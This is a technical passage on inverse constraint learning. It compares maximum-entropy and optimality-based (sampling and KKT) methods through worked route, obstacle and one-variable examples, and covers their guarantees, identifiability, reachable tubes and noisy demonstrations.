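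The demonstrator takes the long route once. If the demonstration is globally optimal, both shorter routes must be unsafe.

The maximum-likelihood learner first closes the short route, which removes 66.5% of the probability and lowers the KL divergence by $-\ln(1-0.665)=1.09$. The middle route then has 73.1% of the remaining probability, and closing it lowers the divergence by another 1.31. Both improvements are far above the threshold, so the learner closes both routes. The probability of the demonstration rises from 9% to 27% and then to 100%.

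Both methods infer that the two shorter routes are closed, although only the maximum-entropy method allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. Under its model, a demonstrator with all three routes open would take the long one about once in eleven trips, so the demonstration could have been one of those trips. The algorithm would close both shorter routes even with $\beta=0$, where the modelled demonstrator picks routes at random. The improvements would then be $-\ln(2/3)=0.41$ and $-\ln(1/2)=0.69$, still well above the 0.1 threshold.

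Because the second improvement is larger than the first, any threshold below 1.09 closes both routes and any threshold above it closes neither, so raising the threshold would not close just one.

The likelihoods do contain some doubt, but the algorithm discards it. Four combinations of closures leave the long route open:

| Closed routes | Probability of the demonstration | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
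| None | 0.09 | 6% |
| Middle | 0.12 | 8% |
| Short | 0.27 | 18% |
| Short and middle | 1.00 | 68% |

If all four combinations were equally likely before the demonstration, as Scobee and Sastry assume, the last column gives their probabilities after it. The learner should then be 86% sure that the short route is closed and 76% sure that the middle one is. Its answer would be more cautious than the optimality-based one if it reported these probabilities, but not if it reported only the most likely combination.

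### One demonstration of the middle route

If the demonstrator takes the middle route instead, the maximum-likelihood answer is less cautious than the one based on exact optimality. An exactly optimal demonstrator would have taken the short route if it were safe, so that route must be unsafe. The long route could be safe or unsafe, because the demonstrator had no reason to take it in either case.

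The maximum-likelihood learner also closes the short route. The long route then has a probability of 26.9%, and closing it would lower the divergence by 0.31, so the learner closes it too. Its evidence for doing so is a single trip that, under its own model, had a 73% chance of avoiding the long route even if it were open.

This second closure depends on $\beta$. With the short route closed, the improvement from closing the long one is

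$$\Delta=\ln(1+e^{-\beta}),$$

which is 0.31 at $\beta=1$, 0.13 at $\beta=2$ and 0.05 at $\beta=3$. It falls below the threshold at $\beta\approx2.25$. Above that value, the learner leaves the long route open.

### Ten demonstrations that disagree

Now suppose only the short route is really closed. Out of ten trips, the demonstrator takes the middle route seven times and the long route three times. These counts are close to the averages of 7.3 and 2.7 that the maximum-entropy model predicts at $\beta=1$.

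Exact global optimality cannot explain these trips. The seven middle trips prove that the middle route is safe. But if the three long trips were optimal, every shorter route would have to be unsafe, including the middle one. In the notation of the integer program,

$$O_{\text{middle}}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad O_{\text{middle}}\ge1,$$

so the program has no solution.

Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrations that cost up to a factor of $1+\delta$ more than the best permitted trajectory. The learner then treats a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. With $\delta=1/3$, the cut-offs are

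$$\frac{3}{4/3}=2.25\ \text{ for a middle trip},\qquad \frac{4}{4/3}=3\ \text{ for a long trip}.$$

The short route costs 2, which is below both cut-offs. The middle route costs exactly 3, so it is not below the cut-off for a long trip. This removes the contradiction, and the program correctly marks only the short route as unsafe.

Any $\delta$ with $1/3 \le \delta < 1$ gives this answer. With a smaller $\delta$, the contradiction returns. At $\delta=1$, the cut-off for a long trip falls to 2, and the learner can no longer prove that anything is closed. The lower limit follows from the trips, because a safe route of length 3 shows that the long trips were at least a third worse than the best. But the trips don't rule out $\delta=1$, since the demonstrator might have ignored an open short route on all ten occasions.

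The maximum-likelihood learner needs no allowance. It may not close a route that appears in the demonstrations, so the short route is the only candidate. Closing it lowers the divergence by 1.09, and the learner stops with the right answer. The evidence is strong, because a demonstrator with all routes open would avoid the short one ten times in a row with a probability of only

$$(1-0.665)^{10}\approx\frac{1}{57{,}000}.$$

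*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) interprets the randomness in the model as the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward. The demonstrator may have had a good reason for the three long trips that the learner doesn't know about. The calculation is the same whether the randomness represents mistakes or the learner's uncertainty.

### What happens as β grows

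The two approaches become more alike as the modelled demonstrator becomes more rational. Let $R^*(C)$ be the highest reward of any trajectory that a constraint $C$ permits, and let $m$ be the number of permitted trajectories that earn it. The partition function can be written as

$$Z(C)=e^{\beta R^*(C)}\Bigl[\,m+\sum_{\text{worse }\xi}e^{-\beta(R^*(C)-R(\xi))}\Bigr].$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows, so the best permitted trajectories dominate $Z$. For $N$ demonstrations of one task with average reward $\bar R$, the log-likelihood then satisfies

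$$\frac{1}{\beta N}\ln P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\bar R-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(C)\ \longrightarrow\ \bar R-R^*(C).$$

To maximise this, the learner must make $R^*(C)$ as small as possible. It cannot go below the reward of the best demonstration, because $C$ has to permit every demonstration. The most likely constraint therefore forbids every trajectory with a higher reward than the best demonstration. If all the demonstrations are optimal, they earn the same reward, and this is the condition behind unsafe-trajectory sampling, which requires every trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstrations to enter the unsafe set.

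When there are several tasks, each has its own partition function, and the limit is the sum of how far each demonstration falls short of the best permitted trajectory for its task. This sum is zero only when every demonstration is optimal.

The methods still differ when the demonstrations have unequal rewards. For the ten trips, maximum likelihood closes only the short route however large $\beta$ is, while assuming exact optimality still leads to a contradiction. Maximum likelihood is right here, but it would return an answer even if its model fitted the data very badly. At $\beta=5$, the probability that a demonstrator with the short route closed would take the long route on exactly three of ten trips is about 0.003%. The algorithm doesn't warn the user of this poor fit, whereas the contradiction in the integer program at least shows that an assumption has failed.

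Ties are another exception. Suppose there were a fourth route, also of length 3, and the demonstrator took the original middle route once. Under exact optimality, this would not settle whether the fourth route was closed. Under the maximum-entropy model with very large $\beta$, the demonstrator chooses between equally good routes at random, so closing the fourth route would double the probability of the demonstration. The divergence would fall by $\ln 2=0.69$, and the learner would close the route. After ten trips by the middle route, the demonstrations would be 1,024 times as likely with the fourth route closed as with it open. That would be convincing evidence of a closure if the demonstrator did choose at random, but many people have a usual route.

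Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the optimality condition for short stretches of a trajectory. An agent starts from a state on a globally optimal demonstration, takes different actions for a few steps, and then continues in the best permitted way. If its total reward from that state onwards is higher than the demonstrator's, it must have violated a constraint during those few steps. The total has to include the continuation because a van might save a minute at one junction but end up on a road that adds three minutes later. In practice, they have to estimate both the dynamics and the value of the continuation, so they treat a higher total as evidence of a violation, not proof.

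### Why the KKT conditions give a different limit

This limit does not give the KKT conditions, although they also describe a perfect optimiser. $R^*(C)$ is the best reward among all permitted trajectories, whereas the KKT conditions consider only those close to the demonstration. The three-route example has no trajectories between the routes, so a learner that assumed only local optimality would conclude nothing about the routes the demonstrator did not take.

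The path over the peg, with heights of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 and a cost equal to the sum of the squared changes in height, shows the difference in numbers. The KKT conditions could not tell whether a thin shelf or a solid block held it up. If the middle waypoint is at height $y$, the best choice for the other two is $y/2$, so the lowest possible cost is

$$4\left(\frac{y}{2}\right)^2=y^2.$$

The demonstration has a cost of 4, so every middle height between −2 and 2 allows a lower-cost path. If the obstacle were a thin shelf, the agent could have gone straight across at height 0 with zero cost. For the demonstration to be globally optimal, the obstacle must fill the whole gap from −2 to 2.

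Maximum likelihood also selects the solid block. Summing over the positions of the outer waypoints gives the middle height $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta y^2}$. At $\beta=1$, 0.468% of this probability lies outside the range from −2 to 2, so the demonstration is $1/0.00468\approx214$ times as probable with the block as with the shelf. This factor grows rapidly with $\beta$.

In their 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues compare the two assumptions on a box-shaped obstacle in a plane. Assuming global optimality, the learner used trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations to prove that part of the box was unsafe. Assuming only local optimality (the KKT method), it could not prove that any area was unsafe, because a horizontal line with no thickness could explain both demonstrations. In a second arrangement, explaining the demonstrations required two separate lines,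 and assuming a single box was enough for the KKT method to recover the whole obstacle, as the global method did.

The maximum-entropy model leads to a KKT-like condition if the learner replaces the partition function with a local approximation. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses such an approximation to learn rewards. With $\beta$ included, the term in its formula that penalises a sloping reward at the demonstration is proportional to $\beta$, so it dominates as $\beta$ grows and forces the slope to zero. At the edge of a forbidden region, the KKT conditions require zero slope only along the edge, and the reward may still increase into the region.

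Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route overall. Their approximation can learn from that driver because it does not compare the driver's route with the better one, which also means it could not infer that the better route is closed.

### The one-variable problem with a noisy demonstrator

In the one-variable problem, a demonstrator chose a number $x$ at a cost of $(x-3)^2$, subject to an unknown limit $x\le\theta$. A single exact choice of $x=1$ was enough for the KKT conditions to give $\theta=1$. A noisily optimal demonstrator would instead choose different values below the limit. For continuous choices the partition function is an integral, as Anwar and colleagues use for trajectories, and the likelihood of $N$ choices is

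$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{-\beta(x_i-3)^2}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int_{-\infty}^{\theta}e^{-\beta(x-3)^2}\,dx,$$

provided that no $x_i$ exceeds $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ enlarges $Z$ and makes the choices less probable. The best estimate is therefore the lowest limit that permits them all, which is the largest $x$ seen:

$$\hat\theta=\max_i x_i.$$

Statisticians know this kind of estimate well. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009) derives the same estimate for the upper limit of a power-law distribution and notes that it is biased because the true limit is larger than the largest data point.

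The size of the bias depends on how often the demonstrator comes close to the limit. Let $f$ be the probability density at the limit. A single choice falls within a small distance $g$ of the limit with probability of about $fg$, so all $N$ choices miss that strip with probability

$$(1-fg)^N\approx e^{-Nfg}.$$

The average gap between the largest choice and the limit is therefore about $1/(Nf)$. Borchert, Michael and Saunders (2026), in *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds*, prove this for large samples from a normal distribution with its tails cut off. The demonstrator's choices follow such a distribution, with mean 3 and variance $1/(2\beta)$ before the cut.

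For a true limit of 1 and $\beta=1$, the density at the limit is

$$f=\frac{e^{-4}}{Z(1)}=\frac{0.01832}{0.00415}\approx4.42,$$

so the average gap is about $0.226/N$. For large $\beta$, $f$ is close to $\beta\lambda$, where $\lambda=4$ is the Lagrange multiplier from the KKT solution. The stronger the pull against the limit, the faster the maximum-entropy learner finds it. These are the average estimates, with the small correction needed at low $N$:

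| Demonstrations | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.791 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

Using ten times as many demonstrations reduces the error by about a factor of ten, as does making $\beta$ ten times larger. When $\beta$ is infinite, one demonstration is enough, as it is with the KKT conditions.

The KKT method needs only one demonstration because it assumes an exact demonstrator. If it received the noisy choices, each would have a positive multiplier, and each would require the limit to equal a different $x_i$. Chou and colleagues' relaxed version handles such contradictions by minimising the total error in stationarity and complementary slackness. For each choice, the error is

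$$|2(x_i-3)+\lambda_i|+\lambda_i(\theta-x_i).$$

If $\theta$ is less than 1 above $x_i$, the best multiplier is $\lambda_i=2(3-x_i)$, which leaves an error of $2(3-x_i)(\theta-x_i)$. This error grows with $\theta$, so the program also picks the lowest limit that permits every choice. Both methods therefore return the largest $x$ seen when given the same noisy data.

A learner that knows $\beta$ could correct the bias. Borchert and colleagues use a correction for distributions with two unknown limits. With only an upper limit, and writing $M$ for the largest choice, it becomes

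$$\hat\theta=M+\frac{Z(M)}{N\,e^{-\beta(M-3)^2}}.$$

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is less safe. The uncorrected estimate never exceeds the true limit if the demonstrator never breaks that limit. The corrected estimate exceeds the limit whenever the gap between the uncorrected estimate and the limit is smaller than average, which for large $N$ happens with probability $1-e^{-1}$, or about 63%. A robot using the corrected estimate would therefore usually permit some forbidden values.

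Noise can also reveal a limit that an exact demonstrator would never reach. If the true limit is 3.5, a perfect optimiser chooses 3, and the KKT conditions show only that $\theta$ is at least 3. A noisy demonstrator with $\beta=1$ sometimes goes past 3, and the largest of 100 choices would average about 3.48. This is strong evidence of a limit, because without one about a quarter of the choices would be higher than that. If there were no limit, the largest of 100 choices would average about 4.77, and maximum likelihood alone would still place a limit there. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold would prevent this mistake, because the probability of a choice above 4.77 is only 0.6%.

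## What guarantees does each approach give?

If their assumptions hold, the optimality-based methods never misclassify a state, but they may leave many undecided. Most guarantees for the maximum-entropy methods instead concern, for example, how much of the demonstrator's avoidance a constraint accounts for, or how errors in the learner's data affect its estimate.

### Why the definite conclusions are correct

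Let $\mathcal{U}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{S}(\theta)$ be the unsafe and safe sets that a constraint with parameters $\theta$ describes, and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every $\theta$ that fits the data, whether the learner tests this with cheaper trajectories or with the KKT conditions. The learner's definite conclusions are the states on which all these candidates agree:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{U}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{S}(\theta).$$

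If $\theta^*$ is the true constraint, the conservativeness theorem states that

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}}\subseteq\mathcal{U}(\theta^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}}\subseteq\mathcal{S}(\theta^*).$$

Chou and colleagues proved this for sampling with a known parameterisation in 2019, and Chou and colleagues proved it for the KKT method in 2020. The proof has two steps:

1. The true constraint always fits the data. It permits every demonstration, because the demonstrator obeyed it. It forbids every cheaper trajectory, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have taken one. In the KKT version, a locally optimal demonstration satisfies the conditions under the constraint that the demonstrator actually faced. So $\theta^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}$.
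2. A state in $\mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is unsafe under every member of $\mathcal{F}$, and therefore under $\theta^*$. The same reasoning applies to $\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}}$.

This argument still holds if $\mathcal{F}$ includes wrong candidates. Adding them can only shrink the two intersections, so the learner may reach fewer conclusions, but those remain correct. The relaxed KKT program for ellipses therefore keeps the guarantee even though it accepts more constraints than it should. The guarantee fails only when $\mathcal{F}$ excludes $\theta^*$.

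### What can exclude the true constraint

The wrong parameterisation excludes the true constraint. Assuming too few boxes can make the learner forbid the safe gap between two obstacles or permit something unsafe. Suppose the unsafe set on a line consists of two intervals, from 2 to 3 and from 6 to 7, but the learner assumes a single interval. The data show that 2.5 is unsafe, and a demonstration through 4 shows that 4 is safe. A single interval that contains 2.5 cannot extend past 4, so the learner guarantees that everything above 4 is safe, including the second unsafe interval. A single interval fits these data, so they give no reason to add another.

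Allowing extra boxes causes no such errors because the extra boxes can be empty, so the true constraint is still among the candidates. A user who knows only that ten boxes are enough can therefore keep the guarantee by allowing ten.

The guarantee also fails if the assumed cost is wrong, as with the van driver who likes the view from the ring road. The KKT method can treat the cost weights as unknown. Its conclusions then remain correct if the true weights lie within the permitted range, but $\mathcal{F}$ is larger. Chou and colleagues compared two ranges, using two demonstrations that had been enough to recover a whole box-shaped obstacle when the cost was known. The first range had two weights, on horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The second had 20 weights on various powers of the movement, each between 0.001 and 5.

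The learner still recovered the whole obstacle with the 20 weights, because every permitted cost penalised movement. With the two weights, it could not prove any state safe or unsafe. These weights could be negative, which would describe a demonstrator who wants the longest possible path, and the demonstrations were locally optimal for that goal even in an empty room. The number of unknown weights therefore matters less than the range of behaviour they can explain.

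Suboptimal demonstrations can exclude the true constraint too, because a trajectory that is cheaper than a clumsy demonstration may be perfectly safe.

The KKT method also requires the "standard regularity assumptions" behind the KKT conditions, which can fail because of how the learner writes a constraint. In the one-variable problem, a demonstrator with cost $(x-3)^2$ chooses $x=1$ because of the limit $x\le1$. If the learner writes the limit as $(x-\theta)^3\le0$, the permitted values are the same, but the constraint's slope is zero at the boundary. No multiplier can then balance the cost's slope of −4, so the learner rejects every limit, including the true one. Writing the limit as $x-\theta\le0$ avoids the problem.

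Real vehicles also move continuously, while the programs check a finite number of points along each trajectory. If a lower-cost trajectory passes through an obstacle between two of these points, the program has to mark a safe point as unsafe. For the grid method, Chou and colleagues proved in 2018 that this cannot happen if the unsafe set lines up with the grid and each cell that a trajectory crosses contains at least one checked point. Without the second condition, they could guarantee only that the states marked unsafe are no further from the true unsafe set than the system could travel during the longest sampled trajectory. In their test with a simple car model, that trajectory lasted 14.1 seconds, so the guarantee was very weak, and the method did mark a cluster of safe cells as unsafe.

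### How much of the unsafe set can a learner identify?

Some unsafe states remain undecided even with unlimited perfect demonstrations. Let $\Delta x$ be the furthest the system can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues proved that, without a parameterisation, the learner can identify unsafe states only if they lie within $\Delta x$ of the boundary.

To see why, compare a solid obstacle with a hollow one that has the same outline and walls of thickness $\Delta x$. The demonstrations avoid both. Any trajectory that enters the solid obstacle must first land in the wall, because one step is too short to clear it. The hollow obstacle therefore explains every violation that the solid one does, so the data cannot show that the interior is unsafe.

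For a building 10 metres square, this shell covers 19% of the floor area with steps of up to half a metre, and about 4% with steps of up to 10 centimetres. In continuous time it shrinks to the boundary, which has no area. A robot with the same step length can safely use the shell alone as its constraint, because it cannot get inside the building without landing in the shell. A planner that takes longer steps could jump over it.

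The shell is the most that can be learned, and the dynamics and the cost can also prevent parts of it from being learned, as the cost did along the straight edges of the U-shaped region.

A parameterisation lets the learner identify forbidden states beyond the shell. If it knows that the obstacle is a solid box, the walls also determine the interior. In general, Chou and colleagues proved that the learner can identify at most the states forbidden by every candidate that forbids the shell. In their U-shaped example, these states did not fill the whole region, and the rest would have stayed undecided however many demonstrations they added. The best-fitting set of boxes matched the U exactly, but the program could not prove that it was the only possibility.

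Safe states have no such limit, because a demonstration can pass through any of them.

### Why local optimality can teach less than global

Any constraint that makes a demonstration globally optimal also makes it locally optimal, but the reverse is not true. With the same data and parameterisation, the candidate constraints under global optimality are therefore a subset of those under local optimality, so a learner that assumes only local optimality can prove no more than one that assumes global optimality. Chou and colleagues used this argument to compare the unsafe states that could be learned under each assumption.

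For the path over the peg, assuming local optimality can prove only that the very top of the obstacle is unsafe, because a shelf of zero thickness would explain the path. Assuming global optimality proves that everything from −2 to 2 is unsafe.

The comparison assumes that the sampling method has found every cheaper trajectory, which no real sampler does. In the one-variable problem, a demonstrator who chooses 1 at a cost of 4 passes up every choice between 1 and 5. If the sampler draws $n$ of these at random, the lowest will be above the true limit by an average of

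$$\frac{4}{n+1},$$

and the values in this gap stay undecided. With 99 samples the gap averages 0.04. The KKT conditions give the limit exactly from the demonstration alone.

Trajectories that only just enter the unsafe set are much harder to sample when the dynamics are complicated. This helps explain why the KKT method learned more about the quadrotor's constraints despite its weaker assumption. The thin obstacle remains a problem for the KKT method only when neither the parameterisation nor the other demonstrations reveal the obstacle's other side.

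### What the greedy bound covers

The greedy maximum-entropy algorithm of Scobee and Sastry has a guarantee of a different kind. After $i$ steps, the total probability $G_i$ that it has removed satisfies

$$G_i\ \ge\ \left(1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right)P_i^*,$$

where $P_i^*$ is the most that any $i$ candidates could remove without forbidding a demonstration. The guaranteed share is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two, 70% for three and 65% for ten. It falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

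Scobee and Sastry took the bound from earlier work on the *maximum coverage problem*, which is to cover as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. The bound follows because, after $k$ steps, the best $i$ candidates together would still remove at least $P_i^*-G_k$ more. At least one of them must remove at least $1/i$ of this gap, and the greedy choice removes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most $(i-1)/i$ of the previous gap, so after $i$ steps at most $((i-1)/i)^i$ of the original gap remains.

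The bound says nothing about whether the constraints are true. Suppose a driver can reach a shop by five routes:

| Route | Probability with nothing closed |
|---|---|
| Mill Street, then the north tunnel | 23% |
| Mill Street, then the south tunnel | 23% |
| Side road, then the north tunnel | 19% |
| Side road, then the south tunnel | 19% |
| Road around the hill | 16% |

Both tunnels are closed, Mill Street is open, and the driver always takes the hill road. The candidates for closure are the two tunnels and Mill Street. The algorithm closes Mill Street first because that removes 46% of the probability, while closing either tunnel would remove only 42%. It then closes one tunnel, which brings the total removed to 65%. The best pair, the two tunnels, would remove 84%, so the algorithm has achieved 77% of the maximum, which is consistent with the guarantee. In the third step it closes the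 other tunnel.

The final answer removes as much probability as the true constraints do, but it includes a false constraint that would keep the driver from making deliveries in Mill Street. More trips to the same shop would not correct it. The optimality-based learner avoids this mistake. The hill road is the least probable route, so it must be the longest. Each side-road route is shorter, and only its tunnel is in doubt, so the learner can prove that both tunnels are closed. It leaves Mill Street undecided.

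More demonstrations do give some protection against false constraints. If the demonstrator would touch each of $m$ harmless candidates on at least 9.5% of trips, the cut-off at a stopping threshold of 0.1, the chance that $N$ independent demonstrations completely miss one or more of them is at most

$$m\,e^{-0.1N}.$$

For 100 candidates, 77 demonstrations bring this below 5%. But the calculation holds only if the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes, and it doesn't cover places like Mill Street that the demonstrator has no reason to visit during the demonstrated task.

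### From a single answer to probabilities

The greedy algorithm returns one constraint with no measure of uncertainty. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead estimates a *posterior distribution*, the probability of each constraint given the demonstrations. A learner can use this distribution to request demonstrations where the constraints are most uncertain, or to plan cautiously there.

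The one-variable problem shows what a posterior adds. Suppose ten noisy choices with $\beta=1$ have a maximum of $M$, and the learner initially considers every limit between 0 and 10 equally likely. The posterior is highest at $M$ and falls off roughly exponentially above it, at a rate of $Nf$, where $f\approx4.4$ is the probability density at the limit. There is then a 95% probability that the true limit is below

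$$M+\frac{\ln 20}{Nf}\approx M+0.07.$$

A value above this is probably forbidden, and a value just above $M$ is uncertain. The probabilities are correct only if the initial beliefs and the assumed $\beta$ are reasonable, so they are not a proven guarantee like the conservativeness theorem.

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Subramanian and colleagues present a neural ICRL method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability, and it can report when there are too few demonstrations to do so. This protects against permitting unsafe behavior, but the constraint may also forbid safe behavior.

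Xu and Liu, in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a more robust estimate of the constraint rather than a guaranteed one. They separate the randomness of the environment from the learner's lack of data. They handle randomness by making the learned constraint sensitive to the risk of bad outcomes, and they generate additional training data to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations.

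### When can a learner identify the constraint?

Convergence proofs for ICRL cover idealised versions of the problem. Kim and colleagues, for instance, treat learning as a game between a policy and a constraint, and give conditions under which repeated rounds lead to a policy close to the expert's in both reward and safety. This guarantee covers only the policy, so the learned constraint could still be wrong in states the policy never visits.

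Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the constraint itself in environments with finitely many states and actions. Since many constraints explain the same expert, they try to recover the set of all minimal explanations. For a hard constraint, their conditions classify each action in each state as follows:

- If the expert takes the action, it is permitted.
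- If the expert never takes it, but taking it once and then behaving like the expert would earn more reward, it is forbidden.
- If the expert never takes it and it would earn no more reward, it is permitted.

These rules determine exactly which actions are forbidden and leave only the size of the assigned cost undetermined. In the van example, they could show whether the approach street or the bridge is forbidden. If the approach street is open, a driver on it will turn round even though crossing the bridge would be quicker, so the crossing must be forbidden.

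But this requires knowing what the driver would do on the approach street, which recordings of him on the ring road don't show. The third rule is also a convention. An optimality-based learner would leave such actions undecided, whereas the minimal explanation permits them because nothing in the expert's behaviour requires a ban.

In practice the learner has to estimate both the dynamics $P$ and the expert's policy $\pi$, and Yue and colleagues show how errors in these estimates spread to the constraint. Let $A$ be an action's *advantage*, the extra reward from taking it once before returning to the expert's policy, and let $V$ be the expected future reward under that policy. With hats for estimates, their bound is

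$$|A-\widehat A|\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bigl|(\widehat P-P)\widehat V\bigr|+\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\bigl|(\pi-\widehat\pi)PV\bigr|.$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $V$ can reach 10. If the estimated transition probabilities for each action are off by a total of 0.01, the first term allows an error of up to $18\times0.01\times10=1.8$ in the advantage. A shortcut that improves the return by less than this could look worthless, and a useless detour could look like a forbidden shortcut. This is the worst case, but it shows why long tasks need accurate models. Yue and colleagues use bounds of this kind to explore where new data would reduce the error most. Their more selective strategy learned constraints more efficiently than the other exploration strategies they tested.

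An active constraint can also make the reward harder to identify. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, where a soft constraint limits the second to 75% of the agent's choices. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$, an unconstrained agent would exceed this limit whenever the second action's reward is higher by more than $\ln3$, or about 1.1. Above that threshold, the constrained agent chooses the second action exactly 75% of the time, whether the difference is 2 or 200.

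Dropping the assumption of a known reward is risky because a learner that estimates reward and constraint together can learn least about the reward where the constraint has the most effect.

### Failure and inevitable failure

Qadri and colleagues show that inverse constraint learning (ICL) recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which limits what any of these methods can identify. Control engineers call this set the *backward reachable tube* of the *failure set*, the states where failure has already happened.

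The proof begins with a lemma that generalises the example of the driver among the trees. A policy can avoid the failure set only by staying out of the whole tube, and staying out of the tube is enough because the tube contains the failure set. The rule against entering the failure set and the rule against entering the tube therefore permit the same policies, so the same policy is best under both.

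The theorem then shows which of the two sets an ideal maximum-entropy learner picks. In the first round, the learner trains a policy without constraints and looks for the function that best separates its states from the expert's. If $\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ measure how often each visits state $s$, the best function is

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

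This is infinite at any state the learner visits but the expert never does. If both are noisy enough to visit every state they can, those states are exactly the tube. The proof assumes perfect training, a function that can take any shape, and an expert who eventually visits every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that the last assumption is hard to meet with one task, but demonstrations of many tasks can together cover the safe states.

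An experiment tested the theorem with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated vehicle driving round a circular obstacle. One version of the vehicle was agile, and the other could change speed and direction less. A standard numerical method gave the true tube for each. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the less agile vehicle's was larger. For a very agile vehicle the tube almost coincides with the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments seemed to recover the failure set.

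The effect of transferring a learned constraint to another vehicle depends on which vehicle it was learned from. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a lorry at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50. A constraint learned from the lorry would keep the car 50 metres from a wall, twice as far as necessary. A constraint learned from the car would permit the lorry to be 40 metres from the wall, where it can no longer stop in time. A controller that checks only the lorry's current state would not detect this, but a planner that looks far enough ahead would find that every continuation from there enters the forbidden set, and so would keep the lorry the full 50 metres away.

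Qadri and colleagues argue that transfer from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the second system too cautious even with such a planner. But they also assume that the more agile system's tube lies inside the less agile system's tube, which seems to imply otherwise. A lorry that can still avoid the wall can stay outside its own tube, and therefore outside the car's smaller one, so the constraint borrowed from the car does not make the lorry more cautious.

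They also suggest learning constraints from several systems and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the car and the lorry, this gives the car's 25 metres. When one tube lies inside another, the combination is no better than the constraint from the most agile system, so the approach helps only if at least one system is very agile or the systems are agile in different ways.

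The theorem does not apply to the optimality-based methods, since it depends on a noisy expert and a learner that marks everything the expert avoids, but the lemma does because it holds for any objective, including that of a perfect optimiser. The lemma also extends to local optimality, at least when there are no random disturbances and the agent can stay safe after reaching its goal. Under those conditions, the failure set and the tube permit the same trajectories, and whether a demonstration is locally optimal depends only on its cost and on which trajectories are permitted.

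An optimality-based learner whose parameterisation can describe both the failure set and the tube would therefore keep both as candidates. It would not determine whether states in the tube but outside the failure set are forbidden, whereas the idealised maximum-entropy learner would forbid them.

A parameterisation can settle the question by excluding the tube, the set of states from which a crash is inevitable. In the 2020 quadrotor test, Chou and colleagues described the buildings as boxes in space. The tube depends on speed as well as position, so the boxes could not represent it, and the demonstrations had to be fitted using the buildings themselves. A constraint on position alone can transfer to a quadrotor with weaker motors, provided that the planner accounts for that quadrotor's momentum.

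## What happens when demonstrations are noisy or suboptimal?

The van driver's recordings can mislead a learner in four ways. He may take a slow route because he misjudged the traffic. He may cross the weak bridge when he is very late. His GPS may place him one street away. Or he may choose well and then lose ten minutes on an icy hill. These errors need different corrections, and a correction for one can make another worse.

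### Imperfect choices

Maximum-entropy methods allow for imperfect choices, and $\beta$ sets how imperfect they are. The learner usually has to assume a value for $\beta$. An estimate that is too low creates false constraints, and one that is too high makes the learner miss real ones. In the three-route example, the greedy algorithm of Scobee and Sastry closed an unused route, one unit longer than the demonstrated one, whenever $\beta$ was below about 2.25. More generally, with the same stopping threshold of 0.1, it closes an unused route that costs $d$ more than the only other open route if $\beta d<2.25$. At $\beta=0.5$ per minute, it closes unused routes that are up to 4.5 minutes slower. At $\beta=0.1$, it closes those up to 22 minutes slower, although a hurried driver would have avoided most of them even if they were open. At $\beta=2$, it closes only those within about a minute, so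 it misses a closed road that would have added two minutes.

Some formulas, including the likelihood in Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper, omit $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. The unit of reward then determines how rational the modelled demonstrator is. For example, measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes makes a modelled driver sixty times as sensitive to the same delay.

A learner can estimate $\beta$ if the demonstrator uses more than one permitted route. If routes are scored by travel time, then under the model a route $d$ minutes slower than another is taken $e^{-\beta d}$ times as often, whatever else is closed. If a driver takes the ring road 18 times and the country lane twice, and the lane is eight minutes slower, the estimate of $\beta$ is $(\ln 9)/8\approx0.27$ per minute. If he takes the ring road every time, the recordings fit any high value of $\beta$ almost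 equally well.

The sampling method deals with imperfect choices through the allowance $\delta$, which resolved the contradiction in the three-route example. But a larger allowance means that the learner can prove less. In the earlier waypoint problem, a demonstration through $(1,1)$ at a cost of 4 proved that a disc of radius 1 around $(1,0)$ was unsafe. If the demonstration may cost up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum, only waypoints that cost less than $4/(1+\delta)$ must be unsafe. These form a smaller disc with

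$$\text{radius}^2=\frac{2}{1+\delta}-1.$$

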